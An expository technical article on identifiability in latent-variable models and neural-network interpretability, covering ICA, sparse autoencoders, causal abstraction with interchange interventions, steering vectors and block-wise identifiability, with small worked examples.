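# Latent causes of data and features computed by a trained network: two kinds of identifiability

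## Data, hidden causes, activations and identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable when no two settings of its parameters predict exactly the same data, so someone with unlimited data could in principle work out the true setting. Identifiability matters most for models with hidden variables, which people use to infer things they cannot measure, such as the individual voices in a recording of several people speaking at once or the brain sources of signals recorded on the scalp. Statisticians proved the first results in the 1950s, and machine learning researchers have since extended them to much more complicated models.

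Researchers in interpretability, a younger field, use the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. They also look for hidden structure and worry that the structure they find is one of many that fit equally well, so they often borrow the older theorems. This is valid only if the same kind of thing is hidden in both cases. To check that, we need notation that distinguishes the world that produced the data from the network that processes it.

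### The process in the world and the network

Write $x$ for one observation, such as an image, and suppose that some process in the world produced it:

$$x = g(z, \varepsilon)$$

The vector $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ holds the latent causes, which nobody observes directly, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $g$ is the mixing function, which turns causes and noise into data. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, give an example in which a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball. The latent causes are the horizontal positions of the three objects, and the observation is the picture with a little random noise added. Causes can act on one another; for example, the robot can push the ball. The usual way to write down such influences is a structural causal model, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to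 Causal Learning*, define as a collection of variables, each a function of its direct causes and its own random input. These random inputs, called exogenous noise in this report, are independent of one another.

A trained feedforward network is a fixed chain of functions:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_\ell = \phi_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \quad \ell = 1, \dots, L$$

Each $h_\ell$ is a vector of numbers, the activation of layer $\ell$. Training chose the weights inside each $\phi_\ell$, and after training they stay put. With the weights and the input fixed, the activations contain no randomness: anyone who runs the same picture through the network twice gets the same numbers twice, give or take rounding in the hardware. (Chatbots do give different answers to the same question, but the software draws the next word at random only after the last layer has finished its arithmetic.)

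Activations have a probability distribution in the sense that $h_\ell(x)$ varies when $x$ is drawn at random from a dataset, and all of that variation comes from $x$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $h_\ell(g(z, \varepsilon))$, so an activation is also a function of the latent causes, with the network as one more stage of mixing. People are tempted to borrow theorems about recovering $z$ from data because, with $h_\ell$ in place of $x$, they look like theorems about interpreting a network.

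### What it means to identify something

Collect everything unknown about the process (the mixing function and the distribution of the causes) into one parameter $\theta$, and let $P_\theta$ be the distribution of data that it implies. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the standard definition. The model is identifiable if

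$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \implies \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

They illustrate identifiability with a coin. If the parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will determine it. Now suppose a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads whenever the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and we cannot tell the two apart however many tosses we see. Identifiability is a property of the model, so a better algorithm cannot make these parameters identifiable.

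For hidden causes the standard trouble needs two of them. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the data simply be $x = (z_1, z_2)$. The density of the data is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of data points is round, and it looks the same after a turn through any angle. So consider a rival account, on which the causes are

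$$z_1' = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, and they fit the data exactly as well. The observation $(1, 1)$ came from the causes $(1, 1)$ on the first account and from $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ on the second. Factor analysts have long known this as the problem of factor rotation.

This ambiguity arises because the cloud is round. If the two causes are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the cloud fills a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees then gives coordinates that are no longer independent, because where $z_1'$ reaches its maximum, at a corner of the square, $z_2'$ has to be 0. Only the original axes give independent coordinates, apart from swapping, flipping or stretching them. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this fact. Suppose that $x = Az$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and the causes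 are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian. Then the data determine the causes up to their order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain informally why the causes can be found: a weighted sum of independent variables is generally closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the combination of measurements that looks least Gaussian is a single cause. The order and scale cannot be determined, because the data stay the same if we reorder the causes along with the columns of $A$, or double a cause and halve its column.

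So the word "identifiable" nearly always comes with a rider. Lachapelle and colleagues put the general form this way: if two models imply the same distribution of observations, then they are equivalent under some stated relation. How much a theorem delivers depends on that relation. Write $\hat z$ for the recovered causes and $z$ for the true ones. The common grades, from strongest to weakest, are these:

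| Grade | Relation | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Component by component, up to order and rescaling | $\hat z_i = c_i\, z_{\pi(i)}$ | Which cause is which, and in what units |
| Component by component, up to order and a function of one variable | $\hat z_i = \psi_i(z_{\pi(i)})$ | Also the shape of the scale: $\hat z_i$ could be the cube of a cause |
| Block by block | $\hat z_{B} = \Psi(z_{B'})$ | How the causes inside a block divide up |
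| Up to a linear map | $\hat z = Mz$, with $M$ invertible | Which directions in the space are the causes |
| Up to any smooth invertible map | $\hat z = v(z)$ | Everything about the individual causes |

The second and third rows follow the definitions for work on hidden causal variables in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes the block grade as weaker but often more realistic. The linear grade guarantees only that each cause is some weighted sum of the recovered coordinates. The coordinates alone don't determine the right weights, so a researcher needs labelled examples to find them. The two Gaussian causes belong in the linear row because a rotation is a linear map. The same grades apply when comparing a learned representation with the true causes (structural identifiability) and when comparing the results of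 two training runs (statistical identifiability).

Knowing the parameters is not always enough to recover the causes of a particular observation $x$. It is enough when there is no noise and the mixing function is invertible. With noise, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note for the linear case, even perfect knowledge of the mixing matrix gives only a probability distribution over the causes of $x$.

### Why nonlinear mixing leaves the causes undetermined

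A photograph is not a weighted sum of the positions of the objects in it, so a more realistic model lets $g$ be any smooth invertible function while keeping the causes independent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that ICA does not work in this setting. If nothing limits the space of mixing functions, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ by far more than order and scale.

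A construction that the statistician Georges Darmois published in 1952 shows why. Suppose the two observed variables are people's heights and weights. Let the first component be height and the second be each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the two components are independent, and together they determine height and weight exactly. But an analyst could have started instead with weight, the sum of the two, or almost any smooth function of both, and built an independent partner for it in the same way. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because applying a one-variable function to each component can give it any distribution, including that of the true cause, while the component itself remains the wrong one. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that two popular families of generative networks, variational autoencoders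 and generative adversarial networks, also bring back the rotation problem because they tend to assume Gaussian causes.

The negative result applies when the only information available is a set of observations drawn independently from one distribution. Later work restores uniqueness by adding assumptions, which *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) broadly divides into limits on the distribution of the causes and limits on the mixing function.

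Auxiliary variables belong to the first sort. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) assumes an extra observed variable, such as a time index or class label, that changes the distribution of each cause while the causes stay independent given its value. Each value of the extra variable imposes its own independence conditions, and one mixing function has to satisfy them all. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the simplest proof, which subtracts the log density of the data under one value from the log density under another. This cancels the term that depends on the unknown mixing function. Given enough sufficiently different values, the remaining terms determine a fixed function of each cause up to a linear map, which ordinary linear ICA then removes. The method recovers only this function of each cause, which in the simplest models is the square,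 so the sign of the cause is lost.

Sparsity means that few of the possible influences are present. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that the causes can be recovered component by component, without an auxiliary variable, from assumptions on the mixing alone, including sparsity. Lachapelle and colleagues instead assume sparsity in how causes depend on their own past and on outside actions. For example, a remote control moves a robot but not a nearby tree.

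One can also restrict the mixing function directly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in the 1999 paper that in two dimensions the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and some further assumptions hold. But too strong a restriction leaves no nonlinearity to undo. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that if the mixing function preserves lengths as well as angles, and has as many outputs as inputs, it can only be a rigid motion, perhaps with a reflection.

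### Sparse autoencoders and "true features"

Interpretability researchers meet an unmixing problem of their own. A single coordinate of an activation vector often responds to several unrelated things, so reading a layer one coordinate at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder is the tool that many of them reach for. It is a small second network, trained on activations that researchers have collected from the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction $d_j$ and adds up the results to rebuild $h$. Training minimises

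$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_j a_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in proportion to its size, which pushes most of the $a_j$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first. The set of directions $d_j$ is the dictionary. To interpret $d_j$, users typically collect the inputs on which $a_j$ is largest and look for what they have in common.

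A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose that the activations always lie on one of three rays from the origin, 120 degrees apart, and take the point at distance 2 along the second ray, $(-1, \sqrt{3})$. Ordinary coordinates describe it with two active numbers and a penalty of $1 + \sqrt{3}$, or about 2.73. A dictionary of the three ray directions describes it with one active number and a penalty of 2. The penalty therefore favours the three directions, although the space has only two dimensions. Because of the ambiguity of scale, doubling $d_j$ and halving $a_j$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty, so users commonly fix the length of the directions.

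All of this is close to ICA. Li and colleagues list the same objective for the sparse coding that Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s and for recent sparse autoencoders. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that dictionary learning, put in probabilistic form, differs from ICA only in having noise and more components than measurements. This similarity explains why people talk about recovering "true features". If activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions, then there is a correct dictionary. The directions correspond to the mixing matrix and the $a_j$ to the latent causes, and one can ask whether the autoencoder has found the right ones up to order and scale. Calling features "true" depends on this assumption, which for real activations is a hypothesis about their statistics, whereas the film of the robot and the ball did in fact contain three objects with positions.

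The training objective also uses only activations from one layer. It has no term for the process that made the data or for what later layers do with $h$. Suppose someone trains a network on the robot pictures to report whether the robot stands to the left of the ball. The position of the tree is a latent cause of every picture, but the network may not use it. It may instead compute the gap between robot and ball, or a crude substitute such as the difference in brightness between the two halves of the frame, which is not a cause of the picture. If a dictionary direction followed the tree's position faithfully, the researcher would have found a cause of the data in the activations, but would still have to intervene on the network to find out whether any later layer depends on it. Anyone who studies such a network is therefore asking either which causes produced the data or which features the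 network computes.

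## When a network counts as computing a feature

People use the word "feature" for three different things. A latent cause is part of the process that made the data, and it would exist even if nobody had trained a network. An activation feature is a direction, cluster or curve in a layer's activation vectors that allows a short description of them. A computed feature is part of the network's calculation, and later layers depend on it.

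The position of the tree in the robot pictures is a latent cause and probably an activation feature, but it is a computed feature only if a later layer uses it. A sparse autoencoder learns only from one layer's activations, so it provides evidence about activation features. A few examples small enough to check by hand show how much activation features can differ from the features the network computes.

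### Structure that later layers do not use

Suppose that a network receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and adds them. In the dataset, $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1, and $x_2$ is always its square. If the first layer copies the inputs, every activation $(t, t^2)$ lies on a parabola. An analyst who plots the activations will find the parabola and can then describe each activation with one number, $t$, instead of two. But the network doesn't use the parabola to do the addition, since it would add two unrelated numbers in the same way.

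Real datasets contain many such relations, and a finite network cannot use them all. Many of the unused relations will still appear in the network's activations, because activations are functions of the inputs. Fully explaining a layer's activations could therefore be harder than fully explaining the network.

Even where later layers use a curve, an autoencoder may divide it differently from how those layers do. Suppose the activations trace a curve through ten dimensions and the autoencoder has 500 dictionary directions. It can cover the curve with 500 short segments, only a few of them active at a time. The later layers might depend on 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely over one stretch where small differences change the answer. The autoencoder places its segments to reduce reconstruction error, and that objective doesn't favor the important stretch.

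The sparsity penalty causes a different mismatch. Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles using four perpendicular directions of length 1: $e_1$ for blue, $e_2$ for red, $e_3$ for square and $e_4$ for circle. A blue square then has the activation $e_1 + e_3$. A dictionary of these four directions reconstructs it with two active numbers, each equal to 1, so the penalty is 2. A dictionary with one direction per object, such as $(e_1 + e_3)/\sqrt{2}$ for the blue square, needs only one active number, $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries have four directions and reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the second has a lower loss for any positive weight on the penalty.

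If later layers use colour to choose a button and shape to choose how long to press it, the network computes colour and shape separately, but the autoencoder returns four features, none of which is colour or shape. A researcher could change the objective to favour separate attributes, but would first have to know that the network treats them separately.

Unused directions also arise from the way networks do arithmetic. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, written $\text{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0)$. Three of them can approximate the square of a number between 0 and 3:

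$$x^2 \approx \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2).$$

The formula is exact at whole numbers. At $x = 3$ the three activations are $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. The output depends only on the weighted sum of the activations with weights $(1, 2, 2)$, so changing the activations within a two-dimensional subspace doesn't affect it. For example, adding $(2, -1, 0)$ gives the activations $(5, 1, 1)$, and the output is still 9.

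Now let $x$ vary evenly between 0 and 3. The activations vary most along a direction of about $(0.77, 0.59, 0.22)$. The output depends on the direction $(0.33, 0.67, 0.67)$, scaled to length 1, which is 37 degrees away. A method that picks the direction of largest variation will therefore miss the one that determines the output. With ten neurons instead of three, nine of the ten dimensions would have no effect on the output.

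In a network this small, the output weights show which direction is the right one. Finding it is harder in a layer of, say, 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions with ten neurons each. The functions have to share neurons, so their ten-dimensional subspaces overlap, and later layers may use only one direction in each. The unused directions tend to be active on the same inputs as the used one, so a researcher who looks at the inputs that activate them most will find a sensible theme for all of them, and may not notice that they are unused.

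### The test by intervention

The remedy is to change a component inside the network and check whether the output changes as the description of that component predicts. To state this exactly, write $F$ for the part of the network that runs from layer $\ell$ to the output. Choose an invertible map $\varphi$ that splits the activation of that layer into two parts, $\varphi(h) = (u, r)$, where $u$ is the component under study and $r$ is everything else. Run the network on a base input $x$ and a source input $x'$. Then keep $r$ from the base, take $u$ from the source, and compute

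$$F\big(\varphi^{-1}(u(x'),\, r(x))\big).$$

A function $f$ of the input is a computed feature at this layer, relative to the split, if it meets these conditions:

- The value of $u(x)$ determines $f(x)$ for every input.
- Some swaps of $u$ change the output.
- After each swap, the output is the one that the description assigns to the base input with $f(x')$ in place of $f(x)$.

Real descriptions rarely meet the last condition every time, so in practice researchers report how often it holds.

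The network that adds two numbers shows why the swap is informative. We could say that it adds $x_1$ and $x_2$, or that it finds the position $t$ on the parabola and returns $t + t^2$. These two accounts agree on every input in the dataset. Replacing the first coordinate of the base $(0, 0)$ with that of the source $(-1, 1)$ changes the activation to $(-1, 0)$ and the output to −1. This is what we would expect under the first account, but it is impossible under the second because $t + t^2$ is never below −0.25.

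The definition mentions the split because the result depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Suppose the output is $h_1$, so $h_2$ has no influence on it. Changing $h_2$ while holding $h_1$ fixed doesn't change the output. But if the researcher holds the sum $h_1 + h_2$ fixed instead, changing $h_2$ also changes $h_1$ and therefore the output, so $h_2$ wrongly appears to be a cause.

ICA has no evidence of this kind, because it works only from the distribution of the data. A trained network has no hidden process to infer. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that in one obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activation functions account for every output. They contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale parts nobody can measure and set exactly. A researcher can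 set any activation in a network to any value and rerun the network as often as necessary.

The choice of variables and the level of description remain open. Geiger and colleagues compare this to cognitive science, where biochemistry is too detailed, and behaviour alone not detailed enough, to explain how someone solves a problem. They want an explanation at the level of an algorithm, with assurance that the algorithm is more than a plausible story.

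Interventions alone do not show what a computed feature means outside the network, though, so data are still necessary. A classifier that separates A from B has the same weights whatever A and B are. To say that a component stands for a robot's position, someone has to run the network on pictures of robots.

### Causal abstraction on a small network

Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction framework treats the network as a low-level causal model $L$ and the proposed algorithm as a high-level causal model $H$. Each model consists of variables and a rule that computes each variable from others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value.

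An alignment connects the two. It assigns each variable of $H$ its own group of neurons, without overlap, and may leave some neurons out. For each group it also gives a function that translates the neurons' values into a value of the high-level variable. Together these functions form a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The alignment also induces a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

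$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)) = \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where Solve gives the values that all the variables take. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons:

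$$Y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

and the output is $Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$. For the inputs 5 and 3 the hidden values are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

They simplify it in three steps and prove that every alignment breaks down into steps of these kinds. First they drop $Y_3$ and let the output depend directly on $x_1 + x_2$. Next they merge $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into a single variable. Finally they merge its values, keeping only whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The result is the familiar algorithm that compares the two numbers and returns the larger one.

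They present this as a constructive abstraction, and it gives the right output for every pair of inputs. But it fails when the hidden variable is replaced with its value from another input. Take 5 and 3 as the base and 2 and 7 as the source. The second number is larger in the source, so after the swap the algorithm should return the second number of the base, which is 3. In the network, the swap sets $Y_1$ to 0 and $Y_2$ to 5 while the sum stays at 8, so the output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 5 + 8) = 6.5$. No source can give 3, because the output is half of 8 plus half of a gap that is never negative, so it is at least 4.

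A better account uses both the size and the sign of the gap. The network computes $d = x_1 - x_2$ and returns $\tfrac{1}{2}(|d| + x_1 + x_2)$. After the swap, $d$ is −5, and this account correctly predicts an output of 6.5. So the network finds the larger number without choosing between the two, which nobody could learn from its inputs and outputs alone.

Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. The usual score for an algorithm is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are the same input in every swap, the score is just how often the network and the algorithm agree on outputs.

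Often no single neuron corresponds to a variable. Geiger and colleagues give a network for the logical AND of two bits, in which the hidden layer holds the bits after a rotation by 20 degrees:

$$Y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad Y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

The output undoes the rotation and is 1 if the two recovered bits add up to 2. Suppose the base is $(0, 1)$ and the source is $(1, 1)$. If $Y_1$ were the first bit, copying $Y_1$ from the source would turn the output to 1. It does not, because the recovered sum is about 2.2. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and then rotating back does give an output of 1, as predicted. The variables lie along tilted axes in the layer, and $\varphi$ in the definition above is the rotation that recovers them.

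Geiger and colleagues also use a larger case with four shapes in two pairs, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They built a network by hand to follow this algorithm on inputs with three possible shapes in each position. They checked by computer that the network agrees with the algorithm on all 81 inputs and all swaps, including the 531,441 combinations of one base input and two source inputs.

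The weights of a network trained on the same task don't show how the network performs it. In earlier work, Geiger and others found that an optimiser can learn a rotation of the hidden layer under which the algorithm fits the network. They call this method distributed alignment search.

### Several explanations can pass

More than one explanation of the same network can pass the test. For example, one network takes two bits $a$ and $b$ and computes whether exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden neurons, $n_1 = \text{ReLU}(a + b)$ and $n_2 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, and it outputs "yes" if $n_1 - 2n_2$ exceeds one half.

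On one account, $n_1$ records whether at least one bit is 1, $n_2$ records whether both are, and the answer is "at least one but not both". This account correctly predicts the answer for all six combinations of $n_1$ (0, 1 or 2) and $n_2$ (0 or 1), including those that no input produces. On a second account, the two neurons together count the ones, and the answer is "yes" if the count is 1. This account also holds under every swap of the pair. A third account, on which the layer checks for "$a$ but not $b$" and for "$b$ but not $a$", fails because the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ produce identical activations.

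Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this systematically. They trained networks on logical functions like this one and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found more than one explanation at every stage of the usual procedure. Several subsets of the network (circuits) reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms aligned causally with the same network, and one algorithm aligned with different subspaces of it. Tiny networks are the easy case, because nobody can list every candidate explanation for a large one. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that uses several complementary criteria instead of one.

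The problem gets worse if $\varphi$ may be any invertible function instead of a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with unrestricted maps, any network aligns perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that the hidden layers map different inputs to different activations and that the later layers can produce every output.

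These assumptions are enough for roughly the following reason. If every input has its own activation, the activation contains all the information about the input, and a flexible enough map can rearrange it so that one coordinate holds any variable the algorithm needs. A swap then produces combinations of coordinates that no input produced. By the second assumption, some activation gives the required output for each of these combinations, and the map can send the combination to that activation. The match with the algorithm therefore comes from the map, and the network contributes only distinct activations and a range of outputs. The argument doesn't apply to the two-bit network above because that network gives different inputs the same activation, and no map can separate them. A wide layer with real-valued activations can easily give different inputs different activations.

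Sutter and colleagues also tested this. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, where a language model has to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". On language models with random weights, their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. When they repeated the original experiments on pairs of shapes, nonlinear maps scored above 80% on random networks, and an earlier finding that the first layer is the easiest to align disappeared.

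So we learn little about a network from a high score under a flexible map. Using only linear maps removes the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues consider this assumption too restrictive and want the framework to allow nonlinear features. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that some features are not linear. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

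In one of their results, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler during training. This suggests that the map's simplicity is informative about the network even when the score is not. At the least, a researcher who reports a high score should run the same search, with the same class of maps, on an untrained copy of the network.

### Steering vectors

The same gap between effect and explanation appears in steering, a popular way to change how a language model behaves. A researcher averages the activations on prompts that display a trait, such as formality, and subtracts the average on prompts that lack it to get a vector $v$. The researcher then adds $\alpha v$ to one layer while the model generates text, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Even if the text becomes more formal, this does not establish that the model represents formality with $v$.

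Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this does not follow. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the model's output scores by approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to the activation. If $v_0$ is a direction with $J v_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. The vector $(2, -1, 0)$ in the squaring network is such a direction. Whenever a direction like this exists, infinitely many vectors steer equally well, and testing outputs cannot show which one is right.

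The algebra is correct, but the premise is harder to establish for real models. $J$ changes with the prompt, so $v_0$ has to be a direction that the later layers ignore on every prompt. There are also about 50,000 scores and only a few thousand activation dimensions, so the shape of the matrix does not guarantee that such a direction exists.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of active dimensions from the spread of activations on 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts cannot span more than 200 dimensions. The spread of activations also describes activation features, while $J$ concerns what later layers use. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge not verifying that the two coincide.

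They tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they built $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts. On 100 other prompts, they steered with $v$ and with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and automatic classifiers scored the text. The mean difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below 0.2, the usual limit for a negligible effect. They also built a second vector from the direction of greatest variance. It was often far from $v$, and for sentiment in Llama it pointed partly the opposite way, yet steering with the two vectors gave scores within 0.27 standard deviations of each other.

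The classifiers may have been too coarse to detect a difference. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ caused large changes in the models' raw scores for the next word. For formality in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved the scores by a distance of about 44, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 41. For truthfulness, the perpendicular vector moved them more than $v$ had.

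They argue that this still supports equivalence because replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the scores even further. The ratio of the smaller distance to the larger was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. However, a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to $v$, so replacing $v$ with it moves the activation $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding a perpendicular vector does. If the later layers responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios are therefore what one would expect if the later layers ignored no directions. Llama's ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, give somewhat more support for equivalence.

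The experiments thus support only the conclusion that different vectors can produce text with similar scores for a trait. This undermines the claim that a successful steering vector must be *the* representation of the trait. Where there are directions that the network ignores, the ambiguity is less serious for someone with full access to the network, who can compute $J$ and remove the part of $v$ that has no effect.

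### Blocks of learned features

If a theorem determines a representation only up to some transformation, do explanations built on that representation still hold after the transformation? Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer this for block-by-block identifiability, in which a theorem recovers groups of coordinates but not the individual coordinates within each group. They consider a learned representation whose coordinates are divided into blocks, with one human concept computed from each block, and assume that the concepts form a constructive abstraction of the representation. They then apply an invertible map $T$ to the representation and ask when each concept still has its own block, and when an intervention that set one block before the map still sets one block after it.

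They prove that $T$ preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it makes invertible changes within each block and then reorders the coordinates. The researcher has to update the correspondence between blocks and concepts at the same time.

Their small example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be bits, each its own block, and replace $x_1$ with a bit $y_1$ that is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, keeping $y_2 = x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the intervention no longer fixes one variable to a constant. The two causal models still correspond mathematically, but the first concept now depends on both new coordinates and can't be located in either one alone.

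The ambiguity left by block identifiability does no harm as long as researchers intervene on whole blocks. A map that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular abstraction by chance, as in a four-bit example from Zaghw and colleagues.

The variables in this theorem are the coordinates of a representation that some tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, has learned from a network's activations, not the causes of the data. Zaghw and colleagues use separate notation for the true factors behind the data and state that these need not coincide with the concepts. The variables are also not necessarily parts of the network's own computation, since the theorem takes the abstraction as given and does not address how to find it or whether the network's later layers respect it.

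Their experiment also had no separate network to interpret, because they trained small autoencoders directly on synthetic observations generated from four known factors. They trained one autoencoder as a reference and ten more, then set aside six of the ten for not reconstructing the data accurately enough. In the reference and the remaining four, they changed a concept by editing its block, translating the edit from the reference to each of the others. The output matched what the true process would have produced, with an error of at most 1.2% of the variance. This confirms that block edits can carry over between models that recover the same factors, which is a result about recovering the causes of data.

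### Objections about levels of description

Some researchers object that a description can use different variables from the network's without being wrong. In the example with the four coloured shapes, someone who finds a "red square" feature and a "red circle" feature has learned that the network represents red. Every red object is one or the other, so combining the effects of the two features gives the effect of red. These researchers also argue that the network's variables are not English words, and that any translation into human concepts involves choosing a level of description.

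The two-bit network has two sound accounts, one using "at least one" and "both" and the other using a count, and neither is more correct. But some accounts still fail the interventional test, as the one that checks for "$a$ but not $b$" did, so being free to choose the level of description does not make every description acceptable.

The composite features also have disadvantages. With ten colours and ten shapes, a composite dictionary needs 100 directions, while a network could use 20. An account made of four composite features can't predict which button the network will choose the first time it is shown a red triangle, but an account with separate colour and shape features can.

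A critic can add that the raw neurons also contain everything the network represents, with no reconstruction error, so if faithfulness at some level were enough, nobody would need a dictionary. Defenders of autoencoders answer that a dictionary is valuable because people can read it, and that knowing which human concepts a network represents would already be a great advance, even without knowing the exact structure it uses. This aim is reasonable, but it differs from finding computed features, and researchers dispute whether autoencoders achieve it.

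Another objection is that the examples show a risk, not an impossibility. This is correct, since the examples are hand-built and give no estimate of how often trained networks contain unused curves or how much the idle directions matter. The objection is strongest for methods that include information from later layers. An end-to-end sparse autoencoder trains its dictionary so that the network's final output stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation, which penalises discarding anything the output depends on. A transcoder is trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation.

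Defenders of single-layer methods who rely on these tools have in effect accepted the critics' main point that activations alone are not enough. The tools also don't solve every example. A transcoder for the squaring network would itself need several ReLU units to turn $x$ into $x^2$, each active over a different range of $x$, and a researcher would still have to add up their contributions to find the square.

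## Consistent representations and correct ones

Interventions test one trained network at a time. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, end up with different weights but often have similar activations. This similarity does not by itself show that the networks have found the real structure of the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that training gives the same representation every time from the claim that the representation matches the causes of the data.

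### What stays fixed and what varies

Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activation of the chosen layer when the network has weights $\theta$. Let $S$ be the set of weights that minimise the expected loss on unlimited data, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be a group of transformations, such as all rotations. The representation is statistically identifiable up to $\mathcal{T}$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if for every two members $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of $S$ some $T$ in $\mathcal{T}$ satisfies

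$$\lVert h_\theta - T \circ h_{\theta'} \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The double bars stand for the largest distance over all inputs. The representation is structurally identifiable if for every $\theta$ in $S$ some $T$ satisfies

$$\lVert T \circ h_\theta - z \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $z(x)$ is the value of the latent causes that makes $x$ most probable.

Both definitions fix the data distribution, the architecture, the loss and the layer, and let training end at any point in $S$. Statistical identifiability compares runs with one another, so researchers can estimate it by training a network twice, without knowing how the data were generated. Structural identifiability compares every run with the latent causes of the data. Researchers can check it directly only when they know those causes, which mostly means using synthetic data.

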